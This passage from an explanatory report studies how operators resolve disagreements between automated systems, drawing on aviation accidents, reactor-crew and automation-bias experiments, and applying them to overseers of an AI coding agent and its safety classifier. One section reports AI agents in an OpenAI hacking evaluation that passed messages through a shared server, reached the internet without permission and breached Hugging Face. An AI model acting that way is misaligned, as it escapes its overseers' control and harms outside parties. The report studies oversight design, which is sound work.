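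A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) separates these effects. It is calculated as:

d′ = z(share of cancers flagged) − z(share of healthy women flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If readers only become more or less willing to flag, both terms move together and d′ stays the same. On these figures, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 1.8, so the radiologists flagged less and also separated the two groups better. But the AI alone had a d′ of about 2.2, so the radiologists could have improved by following it more often, without any skill in spotting its errors.

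### How closely this resembles an AI system and its checker

None of these studies had one automated system check another. The film-review participants weighed a model against a second adviser, the panel members had equal standing, and the car assessments were parts of one system. In the London study, the AI replaced a human reader.

Two other breast-screening studies come closer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with the AI's highest risk score went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a similar arrangement, in which the AI checks cases after two human readers and disagreement can lead to an extra arbitration. The AI in these studies reviews decisions already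 made, as the classifier in Claude Code does, but the decisions are made by people, so the studies still don't show how an operator chooses between two machines.

The checker's role could make operators more or less likely to defer to it. A block labelled "data exfiltration" suggests danger in a way that a second opinion on a film review does not, so operators might defer to it. But they might also override the block because it stops work they want finished.

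Disagreement was also far more common in the experiments than in most deployed systems. The film-review groups saw it in 23 to 70 per cent of cases, and the car buyers in half. By contrast, Anthropic's classifier rarely blocked routine work in the company's own test. Frequency can change how people judge. In the mammography study with 758 examinations, radiologists without AI flagged 59 per cent, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34 per cent of the same examinations during routine work, where cancer is rare. Other differences between a study and a clinic may have contributed, but the percentages from these experiments can't be used to predict how an operator who sees one dispute a month will respond.

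Most participants were also lay people with little to lose. A film-review participant could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. In several tasks, people tended to discount a system after any objection and to trust it more after any agreement, and AI operators are likely to do the same. It is uncertain how strongly this tendency affects someone who knows the codebase and will have to repair the damage. The London arbiters show that expertise and a familiar task don't remove the problem when the deciding evidence is hard to see.

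The experiments also forced a choice between two answers, whereas an operator can usually gather evidence or escalate instead. The only such option for lay participants was the request button in the third film-review experiment, and most who had it never pressed it.

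## How have professional operators coped with contradictory systems?

Pilots, reactor crews and on-call engineers have more training and more at stake than most participants in the experiments on conflicting advice. Investigators have reconstructed some of these professionals' encounters with contradictory systems almost second by second.

### Überlingen: a controller against a collision-avoidance system

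On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. TCAS first warns of nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

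In BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the final minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS calls for a climb in the Tupolev and a descent in the Boeing. Both aircraft start to descend |
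| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent in the Boeing, and its crew comply |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb in the Tupolev, which is still descending |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's captain ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking, so the crew had already begun descending when the TCAS advisory to climb came. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

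The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisory. The system sent nothing to the ground, so he could learn of one only by radio, and he missed the Boeing crew's call while dealing with a third aircraft at another workstation. His colleague on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller also gave the Tupolev crew the wrong position for the Boeing, so the captain looked for it on the right when it was on the left.

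The Tupolev pilots had passed a TCAS course, but the practical part took place in an aircraft on the ground. Their airline had no simulator fitted with TCAS and knew of no advisory they had faced in flight. Their manual was inconsistent. It banned manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to "climb, climb" under "recommendations".

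The Boeing pilots had practised TCAS advisories in a simulator, and the captain had done so only a week earlier. However, their exercises never included a controller's instruction that conflicted with an advisory, and no controller contradicted them on the night. Their correct response therefore shows that they could carry out an advisory promptly, but not that they could have resolved the conflict the Tupolev crew faced.

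The BFU could not establish why the captain followed the controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or he may not have known that the Boeing crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. Rank also mattered, since the captain was the airline's chief pilot and was supervising the flight, while the copilot had no assigned role. The copilot raised the climb advisory twice, but not forcefully enough to make the captain reconsider.

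### The rule that followed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training objectives in 1997 under which a pilot should follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. ICAO reproduced these objectives in a 2002 letter. But the operating procedures for actual flights did not address the conflict and left pilots free to use their own judgement. BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident.

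Two aircraft had also nearly collided in Japan the year before. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot of a Boeing 747 ignored an advisory to climb and continued the descent that the controller had cleared. The pilot of a DC-10 followed his own advisory to descend. The aircraft came within about 10 metres of each other and avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other's planes. Japan reversed its national advice and urged ICAO to adopt a clear rule.

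BFU made the same request three months after Überlingen. Under the procedure that ICAO drew up, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. From November 2003, a separate amendment adopted that March required airlines' operations manuals to include TCAS policy, procedures and training requirements (ICAO, 2003).

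European operating rules are more specific about the conflict. The text in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* gives the TCAS advisory priority over the vertical part of a controller's instruction. This matches what TCAS can do, since it only tells pilots to climb or descend.

BFU supports the rule because an advisory appears only after the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, when there is no time for discussion. It also notes that neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height by eye at night. Most importantly, the advisories work as a pair. The aircraft move apart if both crews follow TCAS, but if one crew instead follows a controller who doesn't know about the advisories, whether they move apart is a matter of chance.

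These reasons don't all apply to an AI checker. Claude Code's classifier doesn't coordinate its verdicts with a second machine, and the person at the prompt can often read the command before deciding. Always siding with the classifier when it blocks a command would also uphold many false alarms.

Controllers have a matching rule. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance. This rule doesn't help if the controller misses the report, as happened at Überlingen, so the BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

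### Do pilots follow the rule?

Years after the rule changed, many pilots were still not flying advisories correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours to assess pilots' responses for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. In *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the results, they classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then pilots were not flying almost a third correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), put the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34 per cent.

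Pilots' own reports were more favourable than the radar study. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The most common reason, at 45 per cent, was that they had seen the other aircraft. ICAO's procedure warns against this because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory. The survey and the radar study may have used different standards for a correct response, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how far pilots misjudged themselves.

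Both results show that a clear rule and compulsory training are not enough to make professionals respond correctly every time. They don't measure how often pilots disobey TCAS when a controller contradicts it, since most advisories probably involve no such conflict. Without comparable figures from before 2003, they also can't show whether the rule improved pilots' responses.

### Air France 447: warnings that started and stopped

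On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. The displayed speeds became unreliable for about a minute, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The Airbus A330 climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

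The stall warning sounded briefly at first and later continuously for 54 seconds. Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to pitch and bank, disappeared and reappeared several times. When it returned, the bars sometimes indicated nose up, although a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. The BEA thought these cues might have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling the nose up.

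The stall warning then became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the aircraft's computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the correct action appeared to bring the danger back.

Air France had taught both copilots to respond to unreliable airspeed by switching off the automatic systems, including the flight director, and holding a known pitch and engine power. They had practised this procedure only at low altitude and had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Neither called for the procedure or mentioned the stall warning aloud. The captain, who was resting when the autopilot disconnected, returned about a minute and a half later, after the aircraft had stalled.

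The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. It also called for a review of the flight director, so that the bars would not reappear during a stall warning with cues that contradicted the right response, a problem that better training alone would not have removed.

An AI checker that stops objecting may likewise have lost the information it needs, so its silence doesn't show that the danger has passed.

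### Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty reading, several alarms

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. This activated MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, the usual warning of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

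Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond with a procedure they already knew, so the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash. The procedure ended with the pilots using two switches to cut off the electric motor that moved the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would. It had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column or the disagreement alerts. They had to recognise one problem, while crews in service had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

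The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They eventually used the cut-off switches and landed safely, but the crew on the next flight did not use the switches.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use the existing procedure if the tail moved by itself. The Ethiopian crew used the switches to cut electric power to the tail, but at high speed they could not move it back with the hand wheel. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots knew about the fault by then, but this crew could not carry out the remedy in the time and conditions they had.

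The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess its assumptions about pilots' responses, accounting for every alert that a failure could produce. It also called for better ways to test such assumptions and for displays that help crews decide which failure to deal with first. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each high reading. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

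AI companies could make the same mistake when they test operators. An exercise that shows a developer one blocked command and no other alerts would not reveal how the developer copes when a failed upload, a classifier error and a production alarm arrive together.

### OpenAI: an alert with two weeks to spare

The most direct evidence about AI operators comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to solve the test tasks in isolation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs of trouble and how its staff responded.

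In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using a shared software server to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

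OpenAI's account of the alert does not include their reasons or describe their training. A plausible explanation is that activity resembling an attack looks normal in a test of hacking ability. Knowing the source of the scanning could have made it seem harmless, but it did not show whether the agents were staying within the limits of the test.

The server failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found signs that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the breach of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

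OpenAI only connected its agents with the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack and a day after a further alert. It then stopped the evaluations. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may require several specialist teams.

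OpenAI has since extended monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to more of its research. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

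Under the new policy, the evaluation pauses unless responders can show that the alert is a false alarm, whereas on 27 June it continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The change makes sense if a needless pause does much less harm than a breach.

If staff used both 30-minute periods in full, the pause could come an hour after a problem was detected. On 11 July, agents took 86 minutes from preparing a malicious data file to extracting the first confidential data from Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have left only 26 minutes to spare.

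OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but the company reconstructed this after it knew what to look for. An earlier page might not have changed the outcome, since the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and people investigated it. The requirement to pause therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the notification.

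### Halden: the same crews with clear and masked signs

Investigators wrote about these four cases because they ended badly, so they can't show how often operators resolve such conflicts successfully. The BEA also examined earlier flights on which speed probes had iced over at cruising altitude, and those crews kept control. An experiment with reactor operators is a better guide to how often crews fail, because it also counted successes.

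The *International HRA Empirical Study* tested methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task. Fourteen licensed crews worked in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. In each of two scenarios, a tube broke in a steam generator, where hot, radioactive water from the reactor heats a separate water supply to make steam. Each crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it.

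In the simpler scenario, radiation alarms indicated the leak, and the emergency procedures led the crew to the right response. In the harder one, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same time. The plant automatically closed its steam valves, and the radiation readings that usually reveal a broken tube stayed normal. Crews had to infer the leak from other signs, mainly an unexplained difference in water level between the generators.

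| Scenario | Time limit | Range of times to isolate the generator | Crews that missed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear indications | 20 minutes | About 10 to 21 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Masked indications | 25 minutes | About 20 to 45 minutes | 7 of 14 |

The same crews attempted both scenarios, so differences in ability between crews can't explain the increase in failures. But the masked version also gave them a second accident to deal with, and the five extra minutes may not have made up for that. The increase could therefore be due to the missing indications, the extra work, or both. With only 14 crews, the true failure rate in the masked version could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

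The crews that missed the limit all found the leak eventually and isolated the right generator. The radiation readings and the water levels supported different conclusions, and crews needed time to stop relying on the indication that their procedures had led them to expect.

### Where the failures came from

| Case | Missing knowledge | Unclear rule | Too little time or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
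| Überlingen | The captain may not have known that the advisories work as a pair | The manual put the controller first but banned manoeuvres against TCAS | 36 seconds, and a copilot with no assigned role |
| Air France 447 | No practice with unreliable speeds at high altitude | A procedure existed, but nobody called for it | Just over four minutes, with the captain absent at the start |
| 737 MAX | The manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash | Several alarms, with no clear order for dealing with them | The Ethiopian crew could not move the tail by hand |
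| OpenAI | Leaders did not know about the agents' message board | Staff could let the evaluation continue without ruling out danger | Two weeks, but unclear rights to decide |
| Halden | Crews had to infer the leak from indirect signs | Procedures relied heavily on readings that stayed normal | A limit of 25 minutes |

The main problem at Überlingen was an unclear rule. The captain heard the correct instruction and his copilot repeated it, but the manual did not clearly say whether it took precedence over the controller's. More practice under the same manual could have left him just as likely to follow the controller. The crew of flight 447 lacked practice more than they lacked a rule. The procedure was to switch off the misleading flight director, but they first had to recognise that the procedure applied.

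The 737 MAX crashes are harder to blame on the pilots' training. The first crew did not know about the function they were fighting, and the second knew about it but still could not recover. Boeing had relied on pilots to make up for a design in which one faulty sensor could both cause the danger and set off confusing alarms.

OpenAI's staff had far more time than any of the pilots, so the speed of their reactions can't explain the outcome. They could also halt, since an evaluation can usually stop while somebody finds out what is happening. Pilots can't pause a flight, and on three of these flights doing nothing would have carried its own dangers. AI operators who can halt safely need less of a pilot's skill at choosing between two instructions in seconds, but they need the authority to halt before they know which system is right.

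## Does meeting failures in training change what operators do later?

An accident such as the loss of Air France flight 447 can't show whether different practice would have changed the outcome. Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can decide who meets a failure during training and then give everyone the same failure later. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several such experiments on a simulated spacecraft.

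### The simulated spacecraft

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits. The system runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they must record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times. These extra tasks compete for attention, much as a developer's other work does while a coding agent runs.

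An automated aid called AFIRA raises an alarm when it detects a fault, diagnoses the cause and, in most versions, recommends what to do. The most automated version also carries out the repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis. Operators can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent conditions. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds, so the software can record which readings the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

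From these clicks, the researchers calculate a verification score:

verification score = relevant readings opened before ordering a repair / all readings relevant to checking the diagnosis

A score of 0 means the operator checked nothing, and 1 means a complete check. If four readings are relevant to a suspected leak and the operator opens three, the score is 0.75. Later experiments also used a stricter version that counts only the readings needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis. Simple faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. For the hardest, the operator must open two readings and also make two changes to the system. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and neither measures whether the operator understood what a reading meant.

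AFIRA combines the roles of an AI system and its checker. Its diagnosis resembles a primary model's answer, and its alarm resembles a checker's objection. But an operator who doubts AFIRA compares it with instrument readings, not with a second automated judge, and the readings clearly contradicted AFIRA when its diagnosis was wrong. A developer looking at a blocked command often has no evidence that clear, so these experiments probably show checking at its most useful.

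### Practice with missed faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to find faults by hand and introduced the diagnostic aid AFIRA on a second day. One student did not follow the instructions, leaving 23 for the analysis. The researchers warned every student that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half then practised with AFIRA working perfectly. For the other half, AFIRA did not report two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on how well they had detected faults.

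Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

At the first missed fault, 18 per cent of those who had practised with misses made an omission error, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only received a warning. These percentages fit two of 11 people and eight of ten. The groups were tiny, but a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. People who had practised with misses also checked the instruments more often when AFIRA reported nothing wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with 14 in the other group.

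By the second missed fault, the omission rate in the warning-only group had fallen to 22 per cent, while the rate in the group that had met failures in training stayed at 18 per cent. People had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the work as from the training. But with the training, they learned it before the first failure that counted, which matters much more if that failure deletes a production database than if it deletes a scratch file.

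Practice with misses made no difference to how people handled the wrong diagnosis at the end. Overall, 74 per cent of participants made a commission error by ordering the repair AFIRA suggested, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. By then, both groups had seen AFIRA miss two faults. They had also checked its diagnoses equally over the first nine faults, with an average verification score of 0.60. Individual habits mattered more, as people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had averaged 0.89 on those earlier faults, compared with 0.49 for people who followed it. The careful checkers may also have understood the system better, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that more checking alone would have prevented the others' errors.

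In an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, recounted by Bahner and colleagues, participants received the opposite training and met wrong diagnoses during practice. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that the aid might fail, but they did not look at the instruments more often when AFIRA was silent. The second result is weaker evidence because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Still, both experiments suggest that people learned which of the aid's functions could fail and did not become more cautious about the aid as a whole.

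It is less clear whether practice with wrong diagnoses made people less likely to follow one later. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21 per cent of participants, about five people, made a commission error in the group's 24-person experiment on this kind of training. Participants who made the error had generally checked less, and so had those who had never seen the aid fail. It is reasonable to infer from this that the training would reduce errors, but five errors are too few to show it directly. With 12 people in each condition, only a split of five errors to none would have passed the usual statistical test.

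Older evidence also counts against such specific learning. In a process-control study by Muir and Moray, distrust of one function spread to others. Researchers who study simple warning systems separate compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while the system is silent. They disagree about whether false alarms and misses affect the two independently. So it isn't settled that experience with one kind of failure always affects only how operators respond to that kind.

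### One wrong diagnosis, then another

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a larger experiment that looked directly at commission errors. The 88 engineering students practised on one day, took a skills test on the next and worked with the most automated version of AFIRA on a third. All of them were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it.

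For half the participants, AFIRA's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many people followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

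Meeting one wrong diagnosis seems to have cut the error rate by more than three-quarters, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The paper reports a p-value below 0.03, whereas Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05. Most of the difference comes from people who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20 correct diagnoses, the comparison is three errors against two, too few to show whether any protection remained at the end of a two-hour session.

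The checking data are more encouraging. In the two groups that worked for the full two hours, people who had met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0 per cent. The gap did not shrink significantly over the session, and the extra checking did not take significantly more time.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while checking stayed high throughout. People who had seen no failure came to trust the aid more, but they kept checking the necessary readings at about the same rate and made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The researchers had expected a run of correct diagnoses to raise trust and reduce checking, and checking to fall further when nothing went wrong. Given these results, an operator's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how carefully they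 check it.

Two features of the experiment limit its use as evidence about training. The early failure happened at the start of the working session, so the result concerns a recent experience on the job, not a lesson from an earlier course. AutoCAMS also exposes mistakes quickly, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. But a developer who approves a harmful command may notice nothing for weeks, and would learn nothing from the failure until somebody pointed it out.

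The researchers also counted commission errors only when AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, so participants who had just become more willing to reject anything it proposed would have scored better. The participants' fuller checking suggests that they weren't only rejecting more, but a complete test would count how often they rejected correct diagnoses, as the film-review experiments did for correct advice.

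### Three routes to the same error

When a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the participant had looked at and what the readings had shown. They compared the answers with the click records and found three ways in which participants came to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Six of the 11 people who made the error accepted the diagnosis without opening all the readings that would have shown it was wrong.

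Four had opened every necessary reading without taking in what they saw, and could not report the readings correctly afterwards. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Of the 77 people who caught the wrong diagnosis, 73 recalled everything they had checked. A questionnaire after the decision can't fully separate failing to notice a reading from misremembering it, but this contrast makes poor memory alone an unlikely explanation.

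The remaining person had discounted the evidence. He knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA, followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

Another experiment in the 2012 paper produced more errors to examine. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of AFIRA and had another 14 work without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 found the true cause. Eleven of the 18 who followed AFIRA had opened every necessary reading. People who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it worked at their normal pace.

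Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which professional pilots, too, looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still got the mode wrong.

These routes call for different kinds of practice. Someone who skips evidence may learn to look for it after an exercise in which the skipped reading was decisive. Someone who already opens everything needs to practise comparing each reading with what the diagnosis predicts, and telling them to check more won't help. Checking more doesn't help with discounting either, but a clear precedence rule might, as it might have for the captain at Überlingen. The 88-person experiment had only one clear case of discounting, so the AutoCAMS work doesn't show what would correct it.

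Operators also checked less when checking took more effort. In the 2012 experiment, they completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for simple faults but 91.1 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people with the most automated version tended to read the instruments but skip the steps that required changing something and watching the result. A developer could similarly read a command without opening the script it runs, even when the danger is in the script.

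### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving a wrong answer or none at all. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two failures in another process-control simulation. Participants first had several trials with an aid that worked perfectly, which made their diagnoses faster and more accurate. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made diagnoses slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

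A likely reason is that people without advice have to work out the problem themselves, whereas wrong advice gives them an answer to accept. This suggests that a checker visibly out of service is less dangerous than one that gives a confident but wrong verdict.

But missing advice is easier to handle only if the operator can tell that it is missing. When AFIRA missed a fault, the screen looked the same as when nothing was wrong, and most people who had only received a warning overlooked the first such fault. Practice with a classifier that fails with an error message would therefore probably do little to prepare a developer for one that silently lets a harmful command through.

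Wickens and colleagues studied people's first encounter with a failure and did not compare ways of training them. Their result still suggests that training should give particular attention to wrong advice, but the AutoCAMS evidence for training is weakest there.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey published a widely known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), in the same year as the 88-person experiment. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey worked on both the review and the experiment, so the two do not represent rival research groups.

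The AutoCAMS results support much of the review. Every participant who worked with AFIRA was warned that it could fail, and many still followed a wrong diagnosis or overlooked a missed fault. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough. A notice telling users that an AI system can make mistakes is unlikely to do better. More time with a correctly working aid didn't teach people to catch its errors either.

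Experiencing a failure is different from hearing a warning or practising with an aid that works. It greatly reduced omission errors after missed faults and commission errors after a wrong diagnosis, but some people still erred in both cases. The experiments agree with the review if "prevent" means eliminate. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues suggested that designers of operator training consider including practical experience of automation failures, citing the review in support.

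If "prevent" includes partial reduction, a disagreement remains, and the experiments don't settle it for commission errors. Practice with missed faults left commission errors unchanged. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check more, but the study recorded too few errors to show much about how many the practice avoided. The clear drop in commission errors followed a failure during the working session itself. A decisive experiment would show people wrong diagnoses in training and test them on another wrong diagnosis days later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 20 to 5 per cent, it would need roughly 75 people in each group, compared with 44 in the Berlin experiment.

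Greater expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots who had an aid for dealing with icing. Accurate advice improved the pilots' decisions, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

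Research on error management training seems to offer more hope of broad transfer. In this method, trainees explore a task for themselves, and instructors encourage them to make mistakes and learn from them. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies that compared this method with training that steers people away from errors, or with exploration that lacks this encouragement. On average, people who received error management training performed 0.44 standard deviations better, a moderate effect. The advantage was about 0.80 standard deviations on tasks structured differently from those they had practised.

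This doesn't contradict the narrow learning in AutoCAMS, because the two lines of research measured different things. In error management training, people learn from their own mistakes, and researchers mostly measured how well they then performed a new task. The AutoCAMS trainees met a machine's mistakes, and researchers measured whether they kept checking the machine. People could become much better at solving unfamiliar problems by themselves and still accept a plausible answer from an aid.

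The meta-analysis is a reason to let trainee AI operators make wrong decisions during practice and work out why, instead of only showing them a recording of someone else's failure. It is not evidence that they will then recognise errors made by a coding agent or its checker.

### What AI operators would need to practise

The AutoCAMS results on specific learning fit in a small table.

| Failure people met earlier | When they met it | Looked more while the aid was silent? | Checked diagnoses more? | Made fewer commission errors? |
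|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed faults | In training | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong diagnoses | In training | No, in an exploratory analysis | Yes | Unclear |
| One wrong diagnosis | At the start of the session | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover every function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. Suppose a developer trains on only one exercise, in which the classifier passes a command that deletes the wrong branches. If the AutoCAMS pattern holds, the developer will afterwards read more of the commands that pass without comment. There is little reason to expect the same exercise to help when the classifier wrongly labels an ordinary upload as data exfiltration, or when the agent gives a persuasive but false explanation of why a block was mistaken.

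The developer would need practice with each of these disagreement states. Training should also cover shared errors and checker outages, both listed in the table at the start, because neither appears as an ordinary dispute. It also needs cases in which the checker is right to object, or trainees may learn to overrule it.

This advice applies results about two functions of one aid to two separate AI systems, a step that none of these experiments tested. The participants were engineering students with a few hours of training, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In the 2008 experiment, AFIRA failed on three of 14 faults, probably far more often than most deployed systems do. All the failures came within hours or days of the training, but Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months and years at work.

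AutoCAMS also had fewer than ten possible faults, each with signs that participants had learned, whereas a coding agent can fail in ways that no exercise has included. The experiments show that practice with missed faults did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, but they don't show how similar two failures must be for practice with one to help with the other. Practice with a missed deletion might prepare a developer for any harmful command that the classifier passes, or only for other deletions. If the learning is that narrow, no course could cover every case, and trainers would have to concentrate on the failures that would do the most damage.

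## How should a simulated rehearsal be designed?

Practice with one kind of failure may not prepare an operator for another, so trainers need exercises that also prepare operators for failures they have never seen. The best evidence on how to design these exercises comes from airline pilots, who train in simulators throughout their careers and often practice the same emergencies in the same form.

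### Pilots who knew what was coming

In a simulator experiment published in 2013, eighteen airline pilots faced three familiar emergencies: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground. The experimenters presented these events both as airlines do in training and in unfamiliar ways that could occur on a real flight. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the training versions. Their responses to the unfamiliar versions were less appropriate and varied more, and some pilots didn't recognise what was happening.

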